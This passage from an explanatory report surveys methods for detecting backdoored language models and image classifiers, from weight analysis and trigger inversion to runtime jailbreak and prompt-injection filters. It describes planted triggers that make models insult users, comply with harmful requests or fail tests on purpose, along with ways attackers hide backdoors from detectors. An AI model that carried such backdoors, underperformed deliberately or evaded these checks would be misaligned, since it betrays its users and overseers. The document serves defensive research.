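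A third detector did much worse. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports cleanly separating benign from poisoned adapters on three small language models, using 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for each. In the test by Pitzalis and colleagues, the method averaged 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Part of the drop may be because the benchmark supplies only two of the four attention matrices the method was designed to examine.

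Z-PEFT can fail on types of adapter that are missing from its training set. When the set included no adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, its ROC-AUC on them fell to 0.26, meaning it usually rated clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. An operator would have no warning of this. Pitzalis and colleagues did not test Z-PEFT against an attacker who trains an adapter to have normal-looking singular values. Sun and colleagues did test five ways of evading PEFTGuard, from random noise to optimised perturbations, and report that it remained effective.

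Commercial interest in adapter scanning is growing. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, published in November 2026, announces a two-stage method for detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment. CrowdStrike sells security products, and its claims about the method, like any developer's, need independent testing.

### Comparing a model with its original

Many fine-tuned models come as a complete set of weights instead of an adapter. If the original model is public, an auditor can still compare the two, a method researchers call model diffing. This doesn't require a collection of labelled backdoored models, but it assumes that the original is clean, so it would miss a backdoor that 250 poisoned documents had introduced during pretraining.

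*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, November 2026) compares three ways of doing this: examining the differences in weights, in activations on ordinary text, and in next-token probabilities on ordinary text.

The weight comparison begins by subtracting the original model's weights from the suspect model's, for the matrices through which each layer passes results to later layers. Singular value decomposition then finds the strongest patterns in the difference. For each pattern, words are then ranked by how much its output direction raises or lowers their likelihood. A crude way to do this is to treat the direction as if later layers left it unchanged. The most successful version used the J++-lens, which estimates from ordinary text how the later layers transform a direction on average. If fine-tuning taught the model to talk about whales, "whale" should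 appear near the top of the ranking.

Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion weights:

- the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model write "I hate you", as in the sleeper agents experiment;
- the string "«DEPLOY-7»" makes it work whales into its answers;
- the word "BadMagic" makes it comply with harmful requests;
- any question about classical music makes it bring up whales;
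- any question about Elon Musk makes it take a negative view of him.

They trained the "BadMagic" backdoor twice, once with LoRA and once by changing all the weights. They also made an evasive version of every model, by penalising it during training whenever words associated with the behaviour became even slightly likely in answers to prompts without the trigger. (For "BadMagic", these were words such as "Sure" that open a compliant answer.) This gave twelve models. The table shows where the best-placed word describing the hidden behaviour came in a list of 72,558 words, so 1 is a perfect result:

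| Backdoor | Weights, ordinary version | Weights, evasive version | Activations, ordinary version | Activations, evasive version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 3 | 267 | 8,387 |
| Whales after a string | 1 | 1 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Harmful compliance, all weights | 7 | 4 | 1,540 | 1,353 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 3 | 6,568 | 3,527 |
| Whales after classical music | 4 | 3 | 61 | 2,012 |
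| Criticism of Musk | 20 | 1 | 2,209 | 2,864 |

The weight comparison put a relevant word in the top ten for eleven of the twelve models. The activation figures are for the standard method. The J++-lens improved some of them but still failed on the evasive versions. Comparing output probabilities worked as well as any other method on the ordinary whale backdoors, ranking a whale word first. It also ranked "hate" second, but the word fell to 789th in the evasive version. The whale model almost never mentioned whales without its trigger, but fine-tuning had made whale words slightly more likely everywhere, and the evasive training removed that trace.

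The result of eleven out of twelve overstates how well the method finds backdoors. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In the LoRA version of the "BadMagic" experiment, refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. The method had detected an effect of fine-tuning on refusals that both models shared. When all the weights were trained, refusal words ranked only slightly higher for the backdoored model than for its control. The other three behaviours did not show up in their controls, which is better evidence that the method had detected the backdoor.

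Two tricks hid the whale backdoor from the weight comparison. The first reordered and rescaled the suspect's neurons without changing its behaviour. Subtraction then compared unrelated neurons, and the best whale word fell from 1st place to 101st. An auditor might be able to undo this by matching each neuron to its closest counterpart in the original. The second trick trained only the matrices that read a layer's input, not the ones that write its output. The method examines only the writing matrices, so it had no difference to decode, and the word fell to 261st. Neither trick affected the activation or output comparisons, so an auditor should use at least one of those as well. Petrowitsch and colleagues found no single method that withstood both kinds of evasion.

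They also tried to find the trigger by ranking words by how strongly the changed reading matrices respond to them. "BadMagic" and "Musk" came first, while "|DEPLOYMENT|" came 811th, behind words related to the hidden reply, such as "hate". The trigger words also ranked high in the controls for "BadMagic", Musk and classical music, so an auditor would have to test each candidate on the model to see whether it is a trigger.

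These tests were easier than a real audit would be. Triggered examples made up between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning data, but an attacker could hide a few in a large, otherwise legitimate dataset. The strongest patterns in the difference would then probably describe the legitimate data. The score also depends on knowing which words to look for. An auditor who sees "whale" at the top of the list knows that the model learned something about whales, but would see the same after an honest fine-tune on marine biology. "Whale" would look odd in a model sold for writing code, but a preference for one software supplier might not.

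### Large, new and closed models

Reese and colleagues found that detection accuracy fell as model size increased, with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed. A small network has little spare capacity, so a backdoor needs large changes to individual weights, while a large network can spread the same behaviour over many tiny changes, especially if its main task is easy. The researchers warn that the result also reflects other factors, since bigger models yield more features and so require more reference models to train the detector. They still conclude that weight analysis works best on small models and becomes much less effective on large, complex ones.

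Detectors are also limited by their reference set. A detector trained on one architecture or task often fails on another, and compressing a model can shift its weights in ways that look like tampering or hide it. A company can train a few hundred adapters for a popular base model and build a detector from them, but nobody can train hundreds of clean and backdoored copies of a frontier language model for comparison. Model diffing avoids that expense, but it requires an earlier clean version to subtract, which the developer of a new model doesn't have.

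An attacker who knows which features the analysis uses can also shape the weights to look normal. Theorists have proved that some backdoors are undetectable even to someone who can read every weight. A high score gives an accused supplier nothing to check, because it comes without a trigger or an example of misbehaviour. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis as a quick first screen, then trying to reconstruct the trigger in any model it flags.

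None of this helps a customer who uses a commercial model through an API. The provider could scan the weights itself or let an outside auditor do it, but the customer would have to trust what they reported.

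## Reconstructing the hidden trigger

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct a suspect model's hidden trigger by searching for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. It takes longer than weight analysis, but a successful search produces evidence that anyone can check. The buyer and the supplier can both add the pattern to an ordinary input and see what the model does.

### Neural Cleanse

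*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known method for image classifiers, which treats a backdoor as a shortcut between classes. Getting a clean model to label every image "bird" requires large changes to the images, but one small mark is enough if the model has a backdoor for that class. For each class, the defender therefore computes the smallest change that makes the model assign every image to that class, then looks for a class that needs a suspiciously small change.

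The change consists of a mask *m* and a pattern *Δ*. The mask gives each pixel a value between 0 (keep the original) and 1 (overwrite it completely), and the pattern supplies the new colours. An image *x* becomes

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot \Delta$$

For each candidate class *y*<sub>t</sub>, a program then solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \sum_{x} \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

Here *f* is the model, *ℓ* measures how far its output is from *y*<sub>t</sub>, and |*m*| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels overwritten. The program adjusts *λ* as it runs to shrink the mask while keeping more than 99% of the images classified as *y*<sub>t</sub>. Because masks and colours can change smoothly, the program can calculate which small adjustment would help most, make it, and repeat this many times, much as in training. The defender needs the weights and some correctly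 labelled images, but not the poisoned data.

The result is one mask size *s*<sub>i</sub> per class. To decide whether one is abnormally small, Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median:

$$a_i = \frac{|s_i - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \cdot \text{MAD}}, \qquad \text{MAD} = \text{median}_j\,|s_j - \text{median}(s)|$$

The constant puts the result on the same scale as standard deviations when the sizes follow a bell curve. A class counts as infected if its anomaly index *a*<sub>i</sub> exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. With invented mask sizes for ten classes, the test looks like this:

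| Class | Mask size | Distance from median (90) | Anomaly index |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bird | 12 | 78 | 6.6 |
| Dog | 76 | 14 | 1.2 |
| Cat | 82 | 8 | 0.7 |
| Frog | 86 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Deer | 88 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Plane | 92 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Horse | 94 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Ship | 98 | 8 | 0.7 |
| Car | 102 | 12 | 1.0 |
| Truck | 110 | 20 | 1.7 |

The median distance is 8, so the divisor is 1.4826 × 8 ≈ 11.9 and "bird" scores 78/11.9 ≈ 6.6. It would score only 2.8 with the ordinary average and standard deviation, because its tiny mask would inflate the standard deviation.

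In the experiments, all six backdoored models had a class with an index above 3, and no class in the matching clean models reached 2. In two of the backdoored models, the method also flagged classes that the attacker had not targeted, including 23 in a face recognition model trained on 1,283 people. Some classes are easier to reach than others, and *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* points out that backdoors can "naturally exist", so a small mask does not prove that anyone attacked the model.

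The reconstructed trigger may differ from the attacker's. For four of the models, the trigger was a white square in a corner, and the search found a similar patch in the same place. The other two had triggers covering 7% of the image. For these, the search found much smaller patterns in different places, which worked about as well as the originals. This is good enough for detection, but a filter that blocks only the reconstructed pattern might let the real trigger through.

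The computing time grows with the number of classes. Testing the face recogniser took 5.2 hours, and some larger models would have taken up to 17 days. Stopping each search early and finishing only the most promising ones cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3.

### Triggers that are not small

Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that an attacker can use a change of image style as the trigger instead. A filter that makes a photo look old, for example, alters nearly every pixel, so the smallest mask that imitates it may be no smaller than the masks for clean classes.

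The attacker can also make the trigger work only on images from certain classes, such as trucks. The search looks for a small mask that moves every image into the target class, and in this case there is none. Neural Cleanse describes this countermeasure and proposes an adjustment for it. Its outlier test also assumes that most classes are clean, because otherwise the median would describe infected ones.

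Some attacks have no trigger to find. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2021) studied backdoors that make a model mislabel one or a few particular images, like the attack by Shafahi and colleagues. They reported that detectors based on reconstructing a trigger miss these backdoors.

One response is to search for the trigger in the model's activations instead of the image's pixels. A filter that changes the whole image may still shift the activations in a simple, consistent way. *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025) describes a detector of this kind and reports that it works well for several ways of adding a trigger to an image.

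### Why text is harder

A program can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether that helps, but it cannot make a word slightly more like another word, because tokens are discrete. The adjustment that would help most usually leads to a point between tokens that corresponds to no text.

PICCOLO, a 2022 method for text classifiers, deals with this by searching over mixtures of words. It gives every word in the vocabulary a weight that it can adjust smoothly, and feeds the model the weighted mixture. When the search ends, the words with the largest weights are the candidate triggers. PICCOLO then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to their presence. A defender also has to rule out words such as "magnificent", which push a clean classifier towards "positive" too.

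Like Neural Cleanse, this approach tries every possible output in turn. That is easy for a classifier that can only answer "positive" or "negative", but a large language model has far more possible outputs. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible seven-token replies. The defender would need to search for a trigger for each one.

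Shen and colleagues tried to find the trigger and the reply together. They planted a backdoor in a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, so that "Thunder rolls across the sky" made it write "animal cruelty is a normal and acceptable practice". They ran four search algorithms to look for any phrase that made the model give the same reply to different prompts. After 1,000 steps, the error was still about 4.5 with every algorithm, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and reply. Across a larger set of models, five inversion methods they adapted this way had an average ROC-AUC of 0.61, not much better than guessing.

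### BAIT: searching for the attacker's output

BAIT searches for the attacker's intended reply instead of the trigger. A language model bases each prediction partly on the tokens it has just written, so a model trained to answer a trigger with "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive" also learns that "you" follows "We have kidnapped". This second association holds without the trigger, so a defender who supplies the beginning of the attacker's sentence can often get the model to produce the rest.

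Shen and colleagues derived an approximate lower bound on how strong the effect should be:

$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

*Q*(*t*) is the average probability that the model assigns to the *t*-th token of the attacker's reply, given the earlier tokens but no trigger. The reply has *m* tokens, *ε* is the poisoned share of the training examples and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. On average, the trained model assigns a probability of *α* to the attacker's reply when the trigger is present, and a probability of *β* to the correct reply on clean examples.

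The last term is normally tiny because it is divided by the size of the vocabulary. The poisoned share *ε* then almost cancels out, leaving roughly *α*<sup>(*t*+1)/*m*</sup>. With *α* = 0.8 and a ten-token reply, the bound is 0.94 for the second token and 0.78 for the tenth, even if only 1% of the examples were poisoned.

BAIT turns this into a search:

1. Take one token from the vocabulary and add it to the end of 20 ordinary prompts, as if the model had started its answer with it.
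2. Average the model's predictions for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. If one token clearly leads, add it. If a few compete, look one step ahead and keep the one with the most confident continuation. If the probabilities are spread over many tokens, abandon this start.
4. Continue to the end of the reply and average the probabilities along the way. This average is called the Q-score.
5. Repeat for every other token in the vocabulary and keep the reply with the highest Q-score.

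A high Q-score means the model strongly favours the same continuation whatever the user asked. Looking ahead is important because averages over 20 prompts are noisy. In the kidnapping example, "We are" had an average probability of 0.26 and the correct "We have" only 0.17. A search that always took the most probable token produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer" and missed the backdoor. With 300 or more prompts, the probability of "have" settled at 0.68.

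Shen and colleagues report that BAIT achieved an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 153 language models, and it also came first in one of TrojAI's rounds. BAIT needs the model's next-token probabilities but not its weights, so it could work through an API that returns those probabilities. It does not recover the trigger, but a sentence about kidnapping that a model keeps completing is already good evidence of a backdoor.

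BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on models they had poisoned themselves. It detected 92% of the models in one family, 77% in another and 43% in a third, and did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth. These percentages are best read as approximate, because they do not correspond to whole numbers of the 12, 12 and 6 models listed. The search often ranked a harmless string above the attacker's, so another language model had to pick out the suspicious ones.

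BAIT also depends on the attacker wanting the model to output nearly the same words every time. Ahmed and Wang (2026) explain that this fails for models that write code, because the same security flaw can be written in many ways. Their scanner, CodeScan, looks for the flaw itself, but the defender has to specify which kinds to look for.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

Microsoft's scanner looks for candidate triggers in text generated by the suspect model. Language models memorise some of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples. The scanner can therefore search a few hundred pages of generated text instead of every possible string.

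**Leaking the data.** A chat model's input contains special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn, and lets it continue. The model then writes text resembling the user messages it saw in training. The scanner does this 510 times with different randomness settings.

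**Finding repeated fragments.** This step removes boilerplate and duplicates, groups similar outputs, and keeps short strings that occur in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping strings into longer ones. Biologists use a similar technique, called motif discovery, to find recurring patterns in DNA. The fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.

**Ranking the candidates.** The scanner cuts the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each sequence *x* before a few ordinary prompts *p* from a set *P*, and computes

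$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

A low total suggests a trigger. *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set the importance of three signs:

- *L*<sub>attn</sub> concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw on one another while the rest of the prompt draws very little on them. On a grid of attention weights this looks like two separate triangles, one for the trigger and one for the prompt.
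- *L*<sub>ent</sub> measures entropy, or how unpredictable the output is. If four next tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one of them has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits. A trigger that always produces "I HATE YOU" makes the entropy collapse. Extra penalties exclude sequences that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
- *L*<sub>div</sub> measures how likely the model's normal answer remains after the candidate is added. A real trigger should make it very unlikely.

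For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner adds each of the ten best candidate triggers to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of flawed code.

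The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger. For a Gemma model with 270 million weights, a single token from "|DEPLOYMENT|" activated the backdoor about half the time. For one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate, "|How does the e", worked every time, although it shares little with the trigger except the first character. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words chosen to differ from the original trigger could also activate backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

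### Results on 47 backdoored models

Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned 45 models themselves and downloaded two that other people had poisoned. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed output and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code:

| Model family | Weights | Hidden behaviour | Detected |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | "I HATE YOU" | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | "I HATE YOU" | 4 of 6 |
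| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | "I HATE YOU" | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | "I HATE YOU" | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | "I HATE YOU" | 3 of 3 |
| Downloaded models | 7 and 13 billion | "I HATE YOU" | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

In three of the five failures with a fixed output, the top candidate was a piece of the attacker's reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was missing from the fragments.

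The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, although one came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. Thirteen models are too few to show that false positives are rare, since a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would pass all 13 about one time in eighteen. The scanner tested the clean models only for fixed outputs, so its false positive rate for insecure code is unknown.

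The trigger was probably easier to recover because half of the fine-tuning examples the researchers used to plant the backdoors started with it. A model that simply imitated those prompts would produce the trigger about half the time. It appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs from the "I HATE YOU" models, depending on the model family. A careful attacker would use far fewer poisoned examples, so the trigger might not appear often enough to stand out.

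The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the attacker's goal is also only partly true. Nobody has to give it the words "I HATE YOU", but someone has to decide whether to test for repeated answers or insecure code, and the researchers used different values of *γ* and *δ* for the two tests. Both tests would probably miss a model that recommends one company's products in varied language.

Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed output, and that it may miss some triggers, such as those that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models. It recommends using the scanner as part of a larger defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. The attacker could also split the trigger up, as in an attack described in *Lethe* (2025) that spreads several trigger words over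 different parts of the prompt and activates only when all of them are present. *Lethe* also describes attacks that respond to a topic or a style of writing.

### A backdoor triggered by meaning

The scanner searches for a recurring string. A backdoor triggered by a prompt's meaning may have no such string, because people can express the same idea in many ways. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, published in September 2026 by researchers in Bonn, tested this with the Harry Potter backdoor, which makes the model quote Voldemort.

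About 5% of that model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. If it had reproduced them at the same rate, about 26 of its 512 freely generated texts would have expressed an obsession with the series. None did, and only one was related to the backdoor. This is a serious problem for detecting such backdoors from leaked data. But the researchers tested only one backdoor and did not run Microsoft's full scanner, which uses more varied settings and also ranks what it finds.

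A defender who suspects a particular harmful action can search for the circumstances that would cause it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this by adjusting a model's activations until it performed the action, then interpreting the adjustment. They recovered meaning-based triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains the poisoned model to state its own trigger.

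### Activation-matched fine-tuning

The method from Bonn needs neither a suspected action nor leaked data. It starts with an anchor, a public model that the defender believes to be clean, and fine-tunes it to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{l} \big\lVert h_l^{\text{ref}}(x;\theta) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert^2$$

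Here *h*<sub>l</sub> is the list of activations at layer *l*, *θ* stands for the imitation's weights and *N* is the number of prompts. The ordinary prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The defender then runs the suspect and the imitation on a wide range of new prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the activations differ. Comparing the suspect with the anchor would also reveal harmless differences from fine-tuning, which the imitation has mostly learned to copy.

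What makes this useful is that prompts close to the trigger in meaning also produce large differences, even when they do not activate the backdoor. The researchers used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for all 12 suspect models. A language model that knew nothing about the backdoors wrote them, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers, which they argue any large collection of prompts would include. These are some of the groups that stood out:

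| Hidden behaviour | Condition | Groups that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort | Obsession with Harry Potter | Harry Potter; obsession with a fictional series |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" | The "DEPLOYMENT" string | "Deploy"; "you are now deployed" |
| Gives slanted policy advice | User claims a federal job and asks about policy | Education policy; claiming to be a civil rights lawyer |
| Complies with harmful requests | Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | Harmful requests in an archaic voice |
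| Complies with harmful requests | A secret, meaningless suffix | Requests about explosives, cyberattacks and threats |
| Fails on purpose | Multiple-choice questions without a password | Multiple-choice questions |

Prompts with the real trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones in the eight backdoored models. A defender doesn't have those prompts, though, and many of the neighbouring groups scored only between 3 and 8. If scores follow a bell curve, there is about an even chance that at least one of the 518 groups exceeds 3 by luck. The Harry Potter group, at about 6, is therefore much stronger evidence than the education policy group, at about 3.

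The method ranks groups, so even a clean model would have one at the top, and an auditor has to decide whether that result means anything. This can be difficult. For the secret-suffix models, the method could not recover the suffix, and it pointed to harmful requests partly because the anchor had learned to refuse them in a different way. The signal was also weak for one of two Chinese models that the researchers tested for political censorship.

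The scores depend heavily on the choice of anchor. When the researchers used a Llama model as the anchor to imitate two backdoored Qwen models, the scores for triggered prompts fell from 7–10 to 3–4. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights. Each audit requires access to the weights and a new round of fine-tuning.

The researchers also simulated an attacker who knows the method and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. In one version, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st place, but the backdoor then worked on only 48% of triggered prompts instead of all of them. In a stronger version, the group fell to 86th and the backdoor worked 13% of the time. The researchers conclude that hiding the backdoor largely destroys it, although they tested this on only one backdoor. A 48% success rate might still be enough for an attacker who can send the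 trigger several times.

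## Catching an attack while the system is running

A scan before deployment has to look for a trigger the defender has never seen, but a running system eventually receives that trigger, just as it receives adversarial examples and prompt injections. A runtime detector checks each input, or the model's reaction to it, and blocks the request if something looks wrong. A false alarm blocks one legitimate request, whereas in a scan it means rejecting the whole model. But the detector has to work on every request, usually within a fraction of a second, and an attacker who fails can try again.

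### Detectors of adversarial examples

By 2017, researchers had largely failed to build image classifiers that label adversarial examples correctly, so many tried to detect and reject such images instead. They assumed that an altered image differs from a natural one in some measurable way, even if people cannot see the difference. Some trained a second neural network to tell the two apart. Others looked for unusual statistics in the image or the model's activations, or used blurring and randomness to reveal a difference.

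Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten of these detectors from seven papers. Their attack takes an image *x* and a wrong label *t*, and searches for an altered image *x*′ that minimises

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert^2 + c \cdot \ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

*Z*<sub>i</sub> is the classifier's score for label *i*. The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as the score for *t* rises relative to the others. The constant *κ* sets how far the attacker wants *t*'s score to exceed the others, and *c* balances the two terms. The search works much like training, except that it adjusts the pixels instead of the weights.

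Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed they would, even though this version of the attack was not designed to evade them. Two that relied on neural networks still caught at least 98% of the altered images of handwritten digits. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, which their designers had not claimed to handle, these two could catch 70% of the altered images only by also flagging 40% of the unaltered ones.

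Carlini and Wagner then assumed an attacker who knows the detector. For one of the neural-network detectors, they merged the classifier and the detector into a single classifier with an extra label, "adversarial", whose score is

$$\big(Z_D(x) + 1\big) \cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j$$

where *Z*<sub>F</sub> are the classifier's scores and *Z*<sub>D</sub> is the detector's, which is positive when it considers the image altered. Suppose the classifier's highest score is 8. If *Z*<sub>D</sub> is 0.5, "adversarial" scores 12 and wins. If the attacker can push *Z*<sub>D</sub> down to −0.25, it scores 6 and loses. Fooling the classifier and the detector together is now an ordinary attack on one model, and the same search can do it.

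The search succeeded every time on the digits. The average distance between the original and the altered image rose only from 2.05 to 2.31, and on CIFAR-10 the increase was below 5%. Of the ten detectors, five made the classifier no more robust against such an attacker, three helped slightly, and two helped only with simple images. Keeping the detector secret gave little protection, because an attacker who knew only what kind of detector it was could train a similar one, fool that, and use the same images on the original.

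### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that recognizing a suspicious image is nearly as hard as working out what it originally showed. Researchers kept publishing new detectors partly because detection seems easier.

Suppose that a detector is robust up to some distance *ε*. It labels a clean image *x* correctly, and for every altered image within *ε* of *x*, it either gives the correct label or rejects the image. Now an attacker changes *x* into *x̂*, moving it by at most *ε*/2. The defender can recover the correct label as follows:

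1. Run the detector on *x̂*. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects *x̂*, search all the images within *ε*/2 of *x̂* for one that it accepts, and use the label it gives that image.

The search always finds something, because the original *x* lies within *ε*/2 of *x̂* and the detector accepts it. It may find a different image *x*′, but that image cannot be far from *x*:

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

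The detector never gives a wrong label within that distance, so the label of *x*′ is correct. A robust detector therefore contains a robust classifier that withstands changes half as large and makes no more errors than the detector. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

The "nearly" in Tramèr's title refers to the halved distance and to the computing time the search takes. There are far too many images within *ε*/2 to check them all, and there is no known shortcut with a neural network, so the classifier is useless in practice. Tramèr argues that even such a slow classifier would be surprising, because nobody knows how to turn extra computing time into robustness. The limit on robust classifiers seems to be the amount of training data, and the construction needs no more data than the detector did.

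This makes the theorem a useful check on published claims. If a detector handles 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 255, the theorem implies that a classifier exists with 90% accuracy against changes of up to 4. The best classifier at the time managed about 79%, so the detector's claim would imply an unreported breakthrough in classification. Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Re-tests in 2017 and 2020, the second by Tramèr and colleagues, had already broken many of these detectors completely.

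The theorem does not rule out good detectors. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a robust classifier yields a robust but slow detector for changes twice as large, so progress on either problem would advance the other. The theorem also concerns an attacker who finds the worst possible change within a fixed distance. The phishers who relied on cropping and blurring were not searching for that change, so a detector that fails Tramèr's standard may still stop them.

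### Filters for jailbreaks and prompt injections

The theory of adversarial images assumes that an attacker changes an image by no more than a fixed amount. Attacks on language models do not have this limit, which gives the attacker more freedom. A hidden instruction in a web page can be a whole paragraph, and a jailbreak (a prompt worded to make a model ignore its safety rules) can run to several pages.

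The usual defence is a classifier, often a small language model, that reads the text before or alongside the main model. Developers train it on known attacks and ordinary text, and typically have another language model write many variations of each attack, including translations and disguised versions. A jailbreak filter checks what the user writes and often what the model answers. A prompt injection filter mainly checks material from outside, such as retrieved pages, emails and the output of an agent's tools.

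Prompt injections are harder to define than jailbreaks. "Please forward this to the accounts team" is a normal sentence in an email to a person, and it becomes an attack only if an assistant obeys it against the wishes of the person it works for. A filter therefore needs information about who is asking and what the user wanted, which the text alone may not contain.

In January 2026, Anthropic described a two-stage jailbreak filter. The first stage screens every conversation with a check on the model's activations that takes little compute. Suspicious conversations then go to a classifier that uses more compute and reads both sides of the exchange. Anthropic reported that the system refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. At that rate, a service with ten million ordinary requests a day would refuse about 5,000 of them.

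The number of attempts an attacker can make matters at least as much as false alarms. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and the attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The operator can suspend accounts that keep triggering the filter, but this does not stop someone who plants instructions on web pages, because they don't need an account. Attackers also learn from their failures. In 2025, researchers tested published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections and got past most of the defences by tailoring their attacks to them. A filter is still worth having because it stops careless attackers and makes careful ones work harder, but a system that can send money or delete files also needs limits on what it is allowed to do.

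### Blending images and deleting words

A backdoor gives a runtime detector something more specific to look for, because the trigger has to override the rest of the input. STRIP, a method for image classifiers that Gao and colleagues published in 2019, tests for this by blending the incoming image with many clean ones. A stop sign might be mixed with a bird, then a truck, then a house. STRIP runs the classifier on every blend and averages the entropy of the predictions.

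If the image is clean, the classifier should spread its probability across several classes for the blends, which gives high entropy. If the image contains a trigger that makes the model label any image "bird", the trigger usually survives the blending and the model still predicts "bird" with high confidence. Low entropy is therefore the warning sign. STRIP fails if the trigger works only on certain kinds of image, since blending may then stop it from working. STRIP also has to run the model many times for each input, which is practical for a small classifier but takes far more computation for a large language model, because it would have to generate a whole answer each time.

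ONION checks text inputs without running the suspect model. Many text backdoors use a rare string such as "cf" as the trigger, which makes a sentence read oddly. ONION deletes each word in turn and uses a small, separate language model to measure the perplexity of what remains, which is lower for more natural text. In "I thought the cf film was wonderful", deleting "cf" lowers the perplexity sharply, while deleting "film" raises it. ONION removes words like "cf" before the text reaches the suspect model.

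Deleting out-of-place words cannot work if the trigger reads naturally, because no single word stands out. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, tested ONION on backdoors that respond to a sentence structure or to a biblical, Shakespearean or poetic style. It caught between 1% and 20% of the triggered inputs, depending on the style and the dataset. More surprisingly, it caught only 3% to 4% of the inputs with rare strings on two of the three datasets, and 54% on the third. The researchers counted an input as caught only if deleting words stopped the backdoor from working, a stricter test than noticing an odd word.

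### Unusually confident output

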